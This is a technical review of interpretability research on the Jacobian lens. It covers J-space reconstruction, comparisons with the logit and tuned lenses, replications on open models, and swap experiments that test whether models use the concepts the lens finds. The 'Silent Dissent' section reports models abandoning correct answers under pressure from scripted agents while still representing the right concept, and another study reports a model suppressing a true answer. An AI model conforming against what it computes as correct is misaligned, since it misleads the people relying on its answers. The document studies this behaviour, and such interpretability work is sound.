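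Non-negative least squares finds the best non-negative coefficients exactly, but it doesn't limit how many words it uses. Applied to a whole vocabulary, it could spread an activation over hundreds of words, so it is more useful for refitting coefficients once another method has chosen the words. *A Bag of Concepts?* (2026), a study of J-spaces in open models, combines it with matching pursuit in this way. The oracle lens, an extension to longer phrases, also uses it for a final refit.

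Smith wanted to separate an SAE's dictionary from its encoder, the part of the network that decides which features are active. He kept the dictionary but chose the features with gradient pursuit instead of the encoder. At the same number of active features, these reconstructions preserved more of the language model's predictive accuracy than the encoder's did. A random dictionary of the same size did very badly, so gradient pursuit can't reconstruct activations well from just any directions.

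Gradient pursuit and the encoder often chose different features. They gave strongly active features similar values, but their values for weakly active ones were barely correlated. Smith couldn't tell whether weak activations were mostly noise or whether the methods detected weak features differently. A J-lens reconstruction has no encoder to compare with, so its smaller coefficients deserve at least as much caution.

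Smith also discusses Anthropic researchers' concern that strong reconstruction algorithms may find features the network doesn't use. A language model is unlikely to run an iterative search to read its own activations. Smith considers his own use of such an algorithm safer because an SAE had already learned the dictionary. The J-lens dictionary is also independent of the search, since it comes from gradients. But the search still selects which 25 of the dictionary's many directions to report, based only on how well they reconstruct the activation.

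*Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (2025) builds the dictionary from a model's own activations instead of training an SAE. This needs about a million tokens of text, compared with hundreds of millions for an SAE, and it made dictionaries feasible for models with 405 billion parameters. Replacing activations with ITDA reconstructions harmed the predictions of Pythia models about as much as SAE reconstructions did, or slightly more. In Gemma 2, it harmed predictions substantially more than SAE reconstructions did.

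### More than one right answer

The fruit example has another exact solution that uses only two words:

$$1.6\,(1, 0) + 2.2\,(0, 1) = (1.6, 2.2)$$

The activation can be written as 2 times "fruit" plus 1 times "orange", or as 1.6 times "lemon" plus 2.2 times "orange". Both solutions are exact and use two non-negative coefficients. The remaining pair, "lemon" and "fruit", is excluded because "lemon" would need a coefficient of −1.33. If $k$ were 3, there would be infinitely many exact solutions, because the coefficient on "fruit" could take any value from 0 to 2.

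Gradient pursuit selects "fruit" and "orange" because "fruit" has the highest score at the start. Choosing the solution with the smallest sum of coefficients would give the same answer, since the sum is 3 for this solution and 3.8 for the other. But neither rule considers how the model produced the activation. If an earlier layer had written "lemon" and "orange" separately, gradient pursuit would still select "fruit" and leave out "lemon".

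Blumensath and Davies quote a theorem that gives a condition under which greedy methods avoid this kind of mistake. Suppose the target was produced by some set of directions, the true set, and we write each direction outside it as the best combination of those inside. If the absolute values of the coefficients never add up to more than 1 for any outside direction, the algorithm always picks from the true set. The condition fails when the true set is "lemon" and "orange", because "fruit" is 0.8 of one plus 0.6 of the other, a total of 1.4. It also fails when the true set is "fruit" and "orange", although the algorithm still finds the right answer in that case.

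Category words and near-synonyms probably break this condition often in a real vocabulary, so a word's absence from a reconstruction is only weak evidence that the activation lacks the concept. A tiny change in the activation may also replace "spider" with "spiders", so comparing the overall meaning of two reconstructions is safer than comparing their exact word lists.

### The J-space and its distance measure

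Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space at a layer as the set of points that can be written as a sparse non-negative sum of at most $k$ J-lens vectors. The non-negative multiples of a single J-lens vector form a ray from the origin. Non-negative sums of two vectors fill the wedge between their rays, and those of $k$ vectors fill a $k$-dimensional cone. The J-space is the union of these cones over all choices of $k$ tokens.

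The J-space is not a vector space. With $k = 1$ in the fruit example, it consists of three rays. The points $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ lie in it, but their sum $(1, 1)$ does not. You therefore can't extract an activation's J-space component with a fixed matrix, as you could for a subspace. The component is defined as the point in the J-space nearest to the activation, and finding it requires a new search for each activation. In practice, the component is the point that gradient pursuit finds, which may not be the nearest.

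The remainder is the part of the activation that the sparse sum leaves out, and it can still score well for some tokens. With $k = 1$, the fruit activation's remainder is $(-0.48, 0.64)$, which has a positive score for "orange". "Outside the J-space" therefore means outside this particular sparse sum, not necessarily perpendicular to every token direction.

The paper's formal appendix gives a slightly different definition. It describes the J-space as a union of cones but writes it with spans:

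$$\mathcal{F} = \bigcup_{|S|=k}\operatorname{span}\{v_i : i\in S\}, \qquad d_{\mathcal{F}}(x) = \min_{|S|=k}\|x-\Pi_S x\|$$

Here $\Pi_S$ is the orthogonal projection onto the span of the chosen vectors, and $d_{\mathcal{F}}(x)$ is the distance from the activation $x$ to the J-space. A span includes negative combinations, so these formulas don't enforce non-negativity. This can change the distance a lot. For example, the point $(-1, 0)$, opposite "lemon", is at distance 0 from the span of "lemon" but at distance 1 from the nearest of the three rays. The appendix later lists positive coefficients as a possible restriction, and the experiments use the non-negative version.

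The appendix uses $d$ to compare J-spaces, for example those of two lenses with different vocabularies. The distance between $\mathcal{F}$ and $\mathcal{G}$ is the typical difference between their approximation errors on real activations:

$$\Delta(\mathcal{F},\mathcal{G}) = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_x\big[(d_{\mathcal{F}}(x)-d_{\mathcal{G}}(x))^2\big]}$$

Suppose the fruit activation is the only one, with $k = 1$. A dictionary of "lemon" and "orange" has an error of 1.6. Adding "fruit" reduces the error to 0.8, so the distance between the two J-spaces is 0.8. A one-sided version of this distance counts only the activations that the second J-space approximates worse than the first. It is 0 from the smaller dictionary to the larger one and 0.8 in the other direction. Based on this one activation, the larger J-space contains the smaller one.

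This measure compares how much of each activation two J-spaces capture, but not which parts. If one captured 10% of every activation's squared length and the other captured a completely different 10%, their errors would be equal and the distance between them would be zero. This is a limitation for J-spaces because they capture only a small share of most activations.

### How many directions are active?

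Adding another token direction never makes the best possible fit worse, so you can't decide how many to use from the error alone. With 50,257 random directions in 1,600 dimensions, matching GPT-2's vocabulary size and activation width, the best one would account for about 1% of an activation's squared length by chance, and the best 25 together for about a fifth.

Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-lens dictionary with a random dictionary of the same size. They add J-lens vectors one at a time and stop when the next one would improve the reconstruction by less than the next random direction would. The number of vectors added before stopping is the occupancy. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, it is close to zero in the first third of the layers, then rises and levels off at a median of about 25 in the workspace layers. This is why the paper usually limits $k$ to 25.

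Occupancy counts vectors, which can outnumber concepts because several vectors can jointly represent one concept, as "whale", "fish" and "ocean" might after the model reads "shark". Occupancy also depends on the control. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so a dictionary concentrated in those directions could reconstruct them better than a random one even if its words were meaningless. A stricter control would rotate the J-lens vectors or draw directions from the activations. The paper uses rotated J-lens vectors to study attention heads, but random directions to estimate occupancy.

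With $k$ set to the median occupancy, the J-lens vectors explain at most 10% more of the activation variance than the random control at any workspace layer. *J-Space* sometimes shortens this to say that the J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variance, leaving out the comparison with the control. It also warns against reading the figure as a tenth of the model's dimensions or information. Ostrow and colleagues proved that a small share of variance doesn't imply a weak effect on the output.

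All these measurements come from Anthropic's models. *A Bag of Concepts?* extracted J-spaces from three open models, including Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3.6-27B, to test whether J-spaces record which role each thing plays in a sentence. The leading words were a mix of tokenizer noise and grammatical terms, such as "sentence", "noun" and "pronoun" in Gemma and "verb" in Qwen. The grammatical terms suit the task, but the noise shows that a word can help rebuild an activation without being informative.

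### Rebuilding other vectors

Gradient pursuit can decompose any vector in the activation space, including steering vectors and SAE feature directions. Gurnee and colleagues use it to measure how much of a concept's representation lies in the J-space. To get a vector for a concept, they record the activation just before Claude answers "Tell me about [concept]" and subtract the average activation over 100 other concepts. They also build probes for intermediate concepts, such as China in a question that describes the country without naming it. Each probe is the average activation over prompts that imply the concept in different ways, minus the average over all the concepts.

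| Vector | Limit $k$ | Share in the J-space |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | Median occupancy, about 25 | At most 10% beyond the random control |
| Concept vector | 16 | Median of 6–7% |
| Probe for an intermediate concept | 25 | Typically 10–15% |

The figures for concept vectors and probes are shares of the whole vector, without a random control subtracted, so you can't compare them directly with the figure for activations. Even vectors built to represent one nameable concept lie mostly outside the J-space, although in Anthropic's swap experiments the small part inside it has most of the effect on the model's answers.

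Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) applied the tool to a model's persona in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*. They computed an "Assistant Axis" for Qwen3-32B in each of 31 languages. Each axis is the model's average activation when it answers questions as itself, minus its average activation when it plays characters such as an alien, a soldier or an elder.

The axes for different languages point in different directions. Their cosine similarity to the English axis ranges from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish, compared with 0.969 between two independent English runs. Yoo and colleagues rebuilt each axis from J-lens vectors with gradient pursuit. The first word was "recommendations" or "policies" in 26 languages, and "activities", "actions" or "subsidies" in four more. They conclude that most of the axes still encode the assistant.

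The first word is weaker evidence than a full reconstruction would be. At the first step, the remainder is the whole vector, so gradient pursuit picks the token with the highest inner product. A ranking would pick the same token if it treated vector lengths the same way. Only later picks account for overlap. "Recommendations" suits an assistant, but "policies" and "subsidies" may partly reflect the questions, several of which asked about government and economics.

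An Assistant Axis is a difference between two averages, so its negative end is also meaningful. A non-negative reconstruction describes only the positive end, or what the assistant has more of. Yoo and colleagues also ranked all tokens by their inner product with each axis, and found nouns related to assistance at the positive end and mostly Chinese literary terms at the negative end. Finding the literary terms by reconstruction would require reversing the sign of the axis and running gradient pursuit again.

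## Does the Jacobian lens find intermediate concepts better than other lenses?

Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", and it correctly answered 49. Solving this in steps requires computing 21, doubling it to get 42, and adding 7 to get 49. All three numbers appeared in the J-lens readout at the last token. None ranked highly in the first third of the network. They then rose together until about 71% of the way through, where 21 reached the top of the list. The number 42 reached the top at about 79%, and 49 only in the final layers.

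The researchers checked this order with activation patching, using directions that didn't come from the lens. They averaged the model's activations over many prompts in which the first sum had some other value, subtracted the average over prompts in which it was 21, and added the difference to the activation at a single layer. If the other value is 25, a model that uses it should answer 57. Changing the first sum flipped the answer at about 71% of depth and had no effect at earlier or later layers. Changing 42 flipped the answer at about 79%, and changing 49 did so only in the last few layers. Each number ranked first in the readout at the same depth where changing it flipped the answer.

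Nanda finds this agreement compelling because getting the same result from a second method rules out many ways the readout could be spurious. He also points out that the researchers sampled only some of the layers, so the steps may overlap more than the graph suggests. They measured 25 evenly spaced layers, so 71% and 79% are only two measurements apart.

The example shows that the J-lens can reveal intermediate steps, but another lens might reveal them too. In a similar test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to compute 3² − 2 internally while copying an unrelated sentence. Both the J-lens and the logit lens showed "nine" and then "seven". The J-lens's only advantage was that it also showed "arithmetic" and "math" in earlier layers.

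### Six sets of prompts

Gurnee and colleagues systematically compared the J-lens, the logit lens and the tuned lens on six sets of prompts they assembled: multi-hop questions, multilingual prompts, order-of-operations arithmetic, rhyming poetry, associations and typos. Each prompt requires the model to work out a known concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the predicted output. The researchers applied all three lenses at one chosen token position per prompt.

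They count a concept as recovered at $k$ if it is among the top $k$ words at any layer. The share of concepts recovered is called pass@k. To get one number per lens, they plot pass@k against the logarithm of $k$ and take the area under the curve, scaled so that a lens that always ranks the concept first scores 1. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026), which applies the same measure to Mamba models, runs $k$ up to 100. With that limit, a concept whose best rank at any layer is $r$ contributes

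$$1 - \frac{\log r}{\log 100}$$

The score is 1 for first place, 0.5 for tenth, and 0 for hundredth or lower, so moving a concept from tenth place to first counts as much as moving it from hundredth to tenth.

The J-lens scored highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on multi-hop questions and associations, and large on the other four. The tuned lens came last and recovered almost nothing on poetry and associations.

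### Why the tuned lens skips ahead

One of the paper's side-by-side examples is a multi-hop prompt with the answer "red". From the early workspace layers upwards, the J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens showed "Mars" and "red" in the same upper layers, but below 58% of depth it returned fragments such as "vah" and "valea". The tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of depth onwards. It also listed "Mars" in some layers, but ranked it below predictions of the output. The researchers chose these examples to illustrate the other lenses' weaknesses, so the examples explain the scores but add little evidence.

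The tuned lens's training objective penalises it for assigning probability to intermediate concepts. Suppose the model's final output gives "red" a probability of 100%, and an activation halfway through the model contains both "Mars" and enough information to predict "red". A lens that also gives "red" 100% has zero loss, while one that splits its probability equally between "Mars" and "red" has a loss of one bit.

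Lenses that predict the next token score especially low on poetry and associations. In those sets, the readout position comes just before a newline or a full stop, so these lenses return whitespace or punctuation.

Gurnee and colleagues found that, in the first third of the network, the tuned lens has a matrix close to the identity, and its advantage over the logit lens comes almost entirely from its constant term. When they removed the constant, the two lenses gave nearly the same readouts. The constant is the same for every input, so this advantage reflects which tokens are common in general, not the text the model is processing.

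The ranking reverses when the task is to predict the model's next token. The tuned lens was the best of the three at every depth, and through most of the network the J-lens had a higher KL divergence from the model's output than even the logit lens. Gurnee and colleagues consider this desirable because they don't want a lens that anticipates the output. That is reasonable, but poor prediction doesn't show that a lens is good, since a lens made from a random matrix would also predict badly. The result shows only that next-token accuracy is the wrong way to choose a lens for finding intermediate concepts.

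### Where the lenses agree

The researchers also compared the lenses with one another. They measured the cosine similarity between two lenses' directions for the same token, and how closely the lenses' readouts match on ordinary text.

| Depth | Token directions | Readouts |
|---|---|---|
| 0–33% | Logit and tuned lenses similar (about 0.9), J-lens nearly perpendicular to both | No two lenses agree |
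| 38–58% | J-lens and logit lens rise from near 0 to about 0.7 | J-lens and logit lens still differ strongly |
| 62–92% | J-lens and logit lens continue to converge | J-lens and logit lens increasingly agree, tuned lens differs from both |
| Final layers | All three nearly identical | All three show the next token |

The J-lens has its largest advantage over the logit lens between about 38% and 58% of the model's depth. The two lenses' directions are already fairly similar there, but even at a cosine similarity of 0.7, about half of a vector's squared length is orthogonal to the other vector, which is enough to change which words rank highest. In later layers, the logit lens finds much of the same content, and Gurnee and colleagues describe it as very useful in practice.

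### Problems with the evaluation

All of the intermediate concepts in the test are single tokens. This treats the three lenses equally, but it overstates how many of a model's concepts any of them can find. The J-lens does much worse on words of several tokens. Numbers can also be a problem because, as Nanda notes, many models split them into digits, and in those models 21 has no J-lens vector of its own.

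Counting a hit at any layer makes the test easier for every lens. With 25 layers and a cutoff of ten, a lens can return up to 250 different words and score a hit if one of them is right. Someone who reads the lens without knowing the answer has to pick that word out from the rest. The measure doesn't count false positives, and Nanda would like more data on how common they are. The any-layer rule probably also hides some of the J-lens's advantage in earlier layers.

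The comparison also lacks a control word. A lens that favours common tokens can do well on a rank-based measure without detecting anything, and this happened in the failed replication on GPT-2. A version of the J-lens with 99% of its matrix entries set to zero beat the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers when the target was the model's next token. But across 60 prompts it ranked only nine different tokens first, all filler such as commas and spaces. This is less of a risk with targets like "Mars", which are rarely common tokens, but a control would settle whether it happens with them too.

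Finally, the people who developed the lens also chose the tasks, prompts and positions used to test it. They published the prompts, so others can at least run the same test on other models.

### Tests on open models

*The Jacobian lens*, a browser-based tutorial, reports such a test on Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small model with 24 layers. Fitting the J-lens took 100 Wikipedia prompts and about 11 hours on a laptop. The J-lens beat the logit lens on all six sets, although both scored close to zero on poetry and associations. Its advantage was mostly in the middle layers. At layer 17, it ranked 60% of the intermediate concepts higher than the logit lens did, compared with 16% in the early layers. When the prompt was "the season after summer is" in French, the J-lens ranked "season" near the top at layers 16 and 17, while the logit lens ranked it below 999th at those layers.

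Nanda and two collaborators tested a much larger model, Qwen3.6-27B. They fitted their lens on 25 prompts, leaving out the first four tokens of each. They also wrote new prompts suited to the model's abilities. Their measure was the harmonic mean of the concept's ranks, which depends mostly on the best ranks. For ranks of 1 and 1,000, the harmonic mean is about 2, while the ordinary mean is about 500.

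| Prompt set | J-lens's lead over logit lens, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | J-lens score, Qwen3.5-0.8B | Logit lens score, Qwen3.5-0.8B | Nanda's verdict, Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-hop | Modest | 0.530 | 0.262 | Weak |
| Multilingual | Substantial | 0.484 | 0.265 | Replicated |
| Order of operations | Substantial | 0.638 | 0.242 | Failed |
| Poetry | Substantial | 0.039 | 0.031 | Failed |
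| Associations | Modest | 0.053 | 0.003 | Replicated, despite poor scores |
| Typos | Substantial | 0.781 | 0.432 | Replicated |

Nanda counts associations as a success because his prompts allowed only one correct word, and other relevant words ranked well when he inspected examples by hand. He may be right, but inspection by hand is weaker evidence than a score. He suggests that the poetry and arithmetic failures could come from experimenter error or from the model being less capable than Claude. Limited ability could explain the poetry result, since the 0.8-billion-parameter model also scored close to zero there. It explains the arithmetic result less convincingly, because that much smaller model did well on Anthropic's arithmetic prompts. The difference more likely comes from the new prompts or the experimental setup.

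*JLence* compared the two lenses on a single question, about the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower is. In two Qwen2.5 and two Gemma 2 models, "Paris" entered the J-lens's top 100 between 12 and 26 layers earlier than the logit lens's. In Gemma 2 9B, it topped the J-lens readout by layer 25 of 42, with "France" close behind, and topped the logit lens readout at layer 31. However, "Paris" is the answer, and an early "Paris" from the tuned lens would count as skipping ahead. It is more relevant that "France", the intermediate concept, appeared beside "Paris" and came first in the smallest Qwen model.

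*JLence* also measured how often each lens's top word matched the model's own next token. Its results differ from Anthropic's and show that the J-lens is not always worse than the logit lens at predicting the next token. At layer 19 of Qwen2.5 7B, the J-lens matched 10.7% of the time and the logit lens 2.7%. In Gemma 2 9B, the J-lens did better through the middle layers but fell behind near the end. The logit lens did as well or better in the middle layers only in the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model.

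Wang and Reid asked Qwen3.6-27B to think of a sport without naming it. While the model wrote about the thud of a boot hitting a sphere, the J-lens gave the unnamed sport a probability of 54% at layer 42, whereas the logit lens returned fragments of punctuation. In Huginn-0125, a looped transformer, the logit lens showed the right word throughout, though weakly, and the J-lens gave it a higher probability. Wang and Reid chose these readouts because they were typical of each model.

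The residual stream may not be the best place to look for intermediate concepts in every architecture. Mamba models keep a recurrent state, a running memory that they update at each token. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* fitted lenses to this state in Mamba-2. In the middle layers, these lenses recovered more intermediate concepts than a residual-stream J-lens on all six prompt sets.

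### What failed on GPT-2

The failed replication on GPT-2 tested only how well the lenses predict upcoming tokens. The logit lens predicted the next token better than the J-lens at every layer of GPT-2 small and at all but one layer of GPT-2 medium. Refitting the J-lens for GPT-2 small on 150 sequences instead of 30 didn't change the result.

The next-token result is expected from Anthropic's own comparison. The J-lens's failure on later tokens is more surprising, and in GPT-2 medium its disadvantage mostly grew the further ahead the token was. The experiment also conflicts with the claim that the J-lens corrects for changes in representation between layers, at least for predicting text. But it didn't include any prompts with a known intermediate concept, so it doesn't show that the logit lens is better at finding such concepts. The logit lens also works unusually well on the GPT-2 model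 family.

### Reading an unstated step under pressure

*Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026), the most careful independent comparison, studied what happens when a model gives in to a majority. The model first completes a statement such as "the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located is". Three scripted agents then assert the same wrong answer, and the model answers again. Nobody mentions Spain, the intermediate concept. Ni and Zou applied both lenses just before the second answer to see whether "Spain" was still present when the model gave the wrong capital.

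The score is how often the intermediate concept was among the top 100 tokens, minus the same figure for a control concept from an unrelated fact. Subtracting the control deals with the common-token problem. For each model, the layers were chosen on separate development questions and the predictions were registered before the test. The results below are for cases in which the model gave in.

| Model | J-lens | Logit lens | Lens with the larger gap between concept and control, using full ranks |
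|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.85 | 0.06 | J-lens |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.22 | 0.00 | No clear difference |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.24 | 0.05 | Logit lens, slightly |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.03 | 0.00 | J-lens |

For Qwen3.6-27B and Llama, the researchers had picked layers where the J-lens beat the logit lens on the development questions, which gave the J-lens some advantage. Gemma is a fairer test because they chose its layers without looking at the logit lens and predicted that the J-lens would have no advantage. The two lenses did about equally well when Gemma kept its original answer, but the J-lens found the concept much more often when Gemma changed its answer.

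The last column of the table shows the results when Ni and Zou dropped the cutoff and compared full rankings. The logit lens also placed the concept above the control in every model, though only marginally in Llama, and in Gemma it did so slightly more strongly than the J-lens. The information was therefore present in both lenses' rankings, but the J-lens moved the concept into the top 100.

Even the top 100 is a generous cutoff for someone reading a list. With a cutoff of ten, the J-lens's score fell to 0.12 for Qwen3.5-4B and to zero for the other three models. A researcher could use these readouts to test for a concept they already have in mind, but someone skimming the top few words would usually have missed it.

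A low score also doesn't show that the model has dropped the concept. When a coordinator told the models which answer to give, the scores fell to 0.25 for Qwen3.5-4B and almost zero for the others. A model given its answer may not need to compute the intermediate step.

### A nonlinear competitor

All three lenses apply a linear map to the activation before the final normalisation. *iLens* (Banayeeanzade, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) instead passes the activation through the model's own remaining layers, but prevents it from attending to any other position. The readout can then use the model's nonlinear steps without drawing on the rest of the prompt. The method needs no fitting. By default, it also weakens the updates in the last fifth of the layers, which tend to push the readout towards the next token.

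One comparison tested iLens against the J-lens, the logit lens and Patchscopes, a method that inserts an activation into a different prompt and lets the model continue. The score averages top-ten hits over all layers, so a lens scores higher if it finds a concept early and keeps it in the top ten at later layers. Across five text tasks and 18 language models, iLens had the highest average score on most models and generally found concepts at earlier layers than the other methods.

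These results suggest that a linear map misses some of what an activation contains. However, the remaining layers can look up facts as well as translate an activation, so an activation that holds only "France" might produce "Paris" after passing through them. Blocking attention ensures that the information comes from the chosen activation, but doesn't show that the model had already computed the word at that layer.

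Banayeeanzade and colleagues left out the tuned lens, partly because of its training objective and partly because of Anthropic's results. The other open-model tests above also left it out. The evidence that the J-lens beats the tuned lens at finding intermediate concepts therefore comes only from Anthropic's experiments on Claude.

### Size, fitting data or metric?

Model size doesn't explain the mixed results well. The J-lens beat the logit lens on all six prompt sets in a model with 0.8 billion parameters, only about twice as many as GPT-2 medium. In Ni and Zou's study, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model gave much higher scores than the 27-billion-parameter one. Size may still matter for particular tasks, because a lens can't find a planned rhyme in a model that doesn't plan rhymes. The model family also matters. In both of Ni and Zou's Qwen models, the J-lens found the concept many layers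 before the logit lens did, but in Gemma both lenses found it at about the same depth, close to the output.

The amount and type of fitting text seem to matter less. When Ni and Zou refitted the lens for Qwen3.5-4B on dialogue, on Wikipedia and on a mixture, the scores changed by at most about 0.02. Fitting the lens on the same version of the model being studied mattered more. Gemma's score was 0.24 with a lens fitted on the instruction-tuned model under study, and 0.11 with one fitted on the base model. The choice of which gradients to average can also have a large effect, as when skipping early positions improved results on GPT-2.

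The choice of metric accounts for much of the disagreement. The J-lens does best when the target is an intermediate concept and the metric rewards ranking it near the top. Its advantage can disappear when the target is the next token, or when a concept only has to rank above a control. In Gemma, raising the cutoff from 100 to 500 tokens shrank the J-lens's lead from 0.19 to 0.07.

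## Does the model compute with the directions the lens finds?

Researchers test whether a model uses a concept that appears in a readout by changing the activation along the concept's J-lens vector and checking whether the answer changes accordingly. Gurnee and colleagues mainly do this with a coordinate swap, which replaces one concept with another and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged.

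### Swapping two coordinates

Let $v_s$ and $v_t$ be the J-lens vectors of a source token and a target token at one layer, and let $V = [v_s\; v_t]$ be the matrix with these two columns. The swap changes an activation $h$ to $h'$:

$$c = V^{+}h, \qquad h' = h + V(\sigma(c) - c)$$

The pseudoinverse $V^{+}$ gives the coordinates $c = (c_s, c_t)$ for which $c_s v_s + c_t v_t$ is closest to $h$, and $\sigma$ swaps them. The part of $h$ perpendicular to both vectors does not change.

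Suppose a made-up layer has three dimensions, "spider" has the vector $(1, 0, 0)$, "ant" has $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$, and the activation is $(3.3, 0.4, 2)$. The readout scores are 3.3 for "spider" and 2.3 for "ant", but most of the score for "ant" comes from its overlap with "spider". The coordinates, which account for the overlap, are 3 and 0.5:

$$3\,(1, 0, 0) + 0.5\,(0.6, 0.8, 0) = (3.3, 0.4, 0)$$

Exchanging them gives $0.5\,(1, 0, 0) + 3\,(0.6, 0.8, 0) = (2.3, 2.4, 0)$, so the new activation is $(2.3, 2.4, 2)$. The third number, which could represent something unrelated to animals, is still 2.

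Multiplying out the formula gives a simpler version:

$$h' = h + (c_s - c_t)(v_t - v_s)$$

The activation determines the size of the change in a swap, whereas the researcher chooses it in steering. If the activation contains little of either concept, $c_s$ and $c_t$ are both close to zero and the swap barely changes the activation.

Gurnee and colleagues usually swap at every token position and across a band of layers. Their "clamped" swaps presumably hold the coordinates at their exchanged values throughout the band, since a second exchange at the next layer would swap the concepts back. Swapping at only one layer may be too weak. *A Bag of Concepts?* tried this about three quarters of the way through three open models, with pairs such as "doctor" and "nurse". The probability of the other word rose by at most 0.0048, below the preset minimum of 0.05 for a working swap. One possible reason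 is that later positions could still read the original word from layers that the swap didn't change.

### Swapping an unspoken step

Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8. The J-lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped "spider" for "ant", the top answer changed to 6. They hadn't edited the direction for either number, so later layers appear to retrieve the number of legs for whichever animal the activations represent.

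The researchers repeated this on 50 two-hop questions, choosing each replacement at random from the same category as the original concept. They counted a swap as successful only if the answer implied by the new concept became the model's top prediction. This happened in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

Swaps can also change words that the model plans to use later. Sonnet 4.5 followed the line "The soldier marched into the night," with "Prepared to face the coming fight". The J-lens showed "fight" at the start of the second line. Swapping "fight" for "light" changed the line's ending to "morning light". The model wrote "morning" instead of "coming" before it reached the rhyme, so the planned ending seems to have influenced an earlier word. With a single couplet, though, it's hard to distinguish planning from a simple association between "light" and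 "morning".

Results from a choice game are harder to explain by association. The prompt shows a history of choices between A and B that ended in A, and tells the model that the latest outcome made it happy or sad. The model has to consider whether to repeat or switch, then reply with one letter. The J-lens showed words such as "repeat" in the happy version and "switch" in the sad version. Swapping these words' directions reversed the choice in both versions. "Switch" implies B only because the previous choice was A, so the model still had to combine the strategy with the history.

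The J-lens directions had larger effects than those of the other two lenses. On multi-hop questions, removing the intermediate concept's J-lens vector changed the model's output about twice as much, measured by KL divergence, as removing its logit-lens or tuned-lens direction. KL divergence reflects any change in the output, including one caused by damage to the computation. Swaps are a stricter test because only one new answer counts as a success. J-lens swaps succeeded substantially more often than swaps with the other two lenses on all three Claude models. The logit lens can still find usable directions. In earlier work cited by Gurnee and colleagues, Li and colleagues redirected answers to multi-hop questions by patching along directions decoded with the logit lens.

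Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, ran a larger test on five open models, with 2,400 swaps on each. Their concepts were phrases such as "black hole", which have no J-lens vector. They therefore took a direction for each phrase from the model's activations after it had processed the phrase, and used the average Jacobians to translate the direction between layers. They paired each question with the same question about a different concept. The table shows how often the paired question's answer entered the top ten after an edit, which is a more lenient criterion than Anthropic's.

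| Model | Full swap | Add new concept only | Remove old concept only | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.5% | 39.6% | 4.0% | 3.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48.0% | 40.9% | 3.9% | 3.1% |
| Qwen3 14B | 48.6% | 42.8% | 4.5% | 4.0% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 27.6% | 20.1% | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 60.2% | 58.0% | 5.4% | 1.7% |

Random directions of the same size rarely produced the partner's answer, so the size of the edit doesn't explain the results. Removing the old concept rarely produced the partner's answer either, but it did disrupt the original answer, which stayed in the top ten in only 30% to 43% of trials. The models therefore seem to depend on the concept they start with. The results support the J-lens only indirectly, because the directions came from activations and not from the Jacobians alone.

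### Removing one word

Removing a single J-lens vector can also have a specific effect. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) tested Minerva-7B, an Italian language model, on 25 prompts where it gave a false answer and the study classified the true one as suppressed. Removing the J-lens direction of the false answer made the model give the true answer on 11 prompts. Removing a random direction of the same length never produced the true answer, although it changed the output on seven prompts.

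Removing a word's direction can make the model more likely to say the word. Gurnee and colleagues wrote sentences that imply a concept, such as one about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. They asked Claude either to name the country or to name a country that the sentence was not describing. Removing the J-lens vector for "France" between 38% and 54% of the model's depth hardly affected its ability to name France, but made it fail about five times as often when the task was to avoid France. Removing another country's vector increased failures much less. In later layers, between 75% and 92% of depth, removing the vector for "France" made the word less likely under both instructions.

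Removing the J-lens vector for "France" in early layers made the model say "France" more often, so these vectors do more than push the model to say their words. At that depth, the model seems to use the vector to keep track of which country to avoid.

### One swap, many questions

If later layers use a direction to represent China, the same swap should change the answers to many different questions. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with countries, months, animals and number words, using four concepts from each category. They wrote four kinds of question for each category, such as a country's capital, language and continent. For each kind of question, they swapped all twelve ordered pairs of concepts, which made 192 trials.

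The expected answer became the top prediction in 76 trials, and in 101 at double strength, which subtracts twice as much of the old vector and adds twice as much of the new one. A double-strength swap no longer exchanges the two coordinates. In the spider example, it would leave them at −2 for "spider" and 5.5 for "ant".

Success varied by category. At normal strength, 42 of the 48 country swaps worked, but none of the 48 number swaps did. Month swaps sometimes worked, and animal swaps rarely did. When a swap failed, the model usually kept its original answer, but the expected answer often appeared further down its list of predictions.

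The researchers could predict much of this variation from how strongly the original activation pointed along the source concept's J-lens vector. They call this strength "workspace loading", and it was highest for countries and lowest for number words. One possible reason for the relationship is that, under the formula, a swap makes only a small change when the source concept has a small coordinate. The number results could mean that the model calculates with small numbers outside the J-space, or that it represents them along directions that differ from the number words' J-lens vectors.

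Experiments that don't use the lens also suggest that a model can use the same representation of a country to answer several kinds of question. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) studied geography puzzles in which the model first has to work out a country, then recall a fact about it. The researchers copied the outputs of two small groups of attention heads from one puzzle into another. In some of these tests, the answer for the copied country ranked first about 60% of the time. The copied outputs generally transferred well even between puzzles with different kinds of clue and answer.

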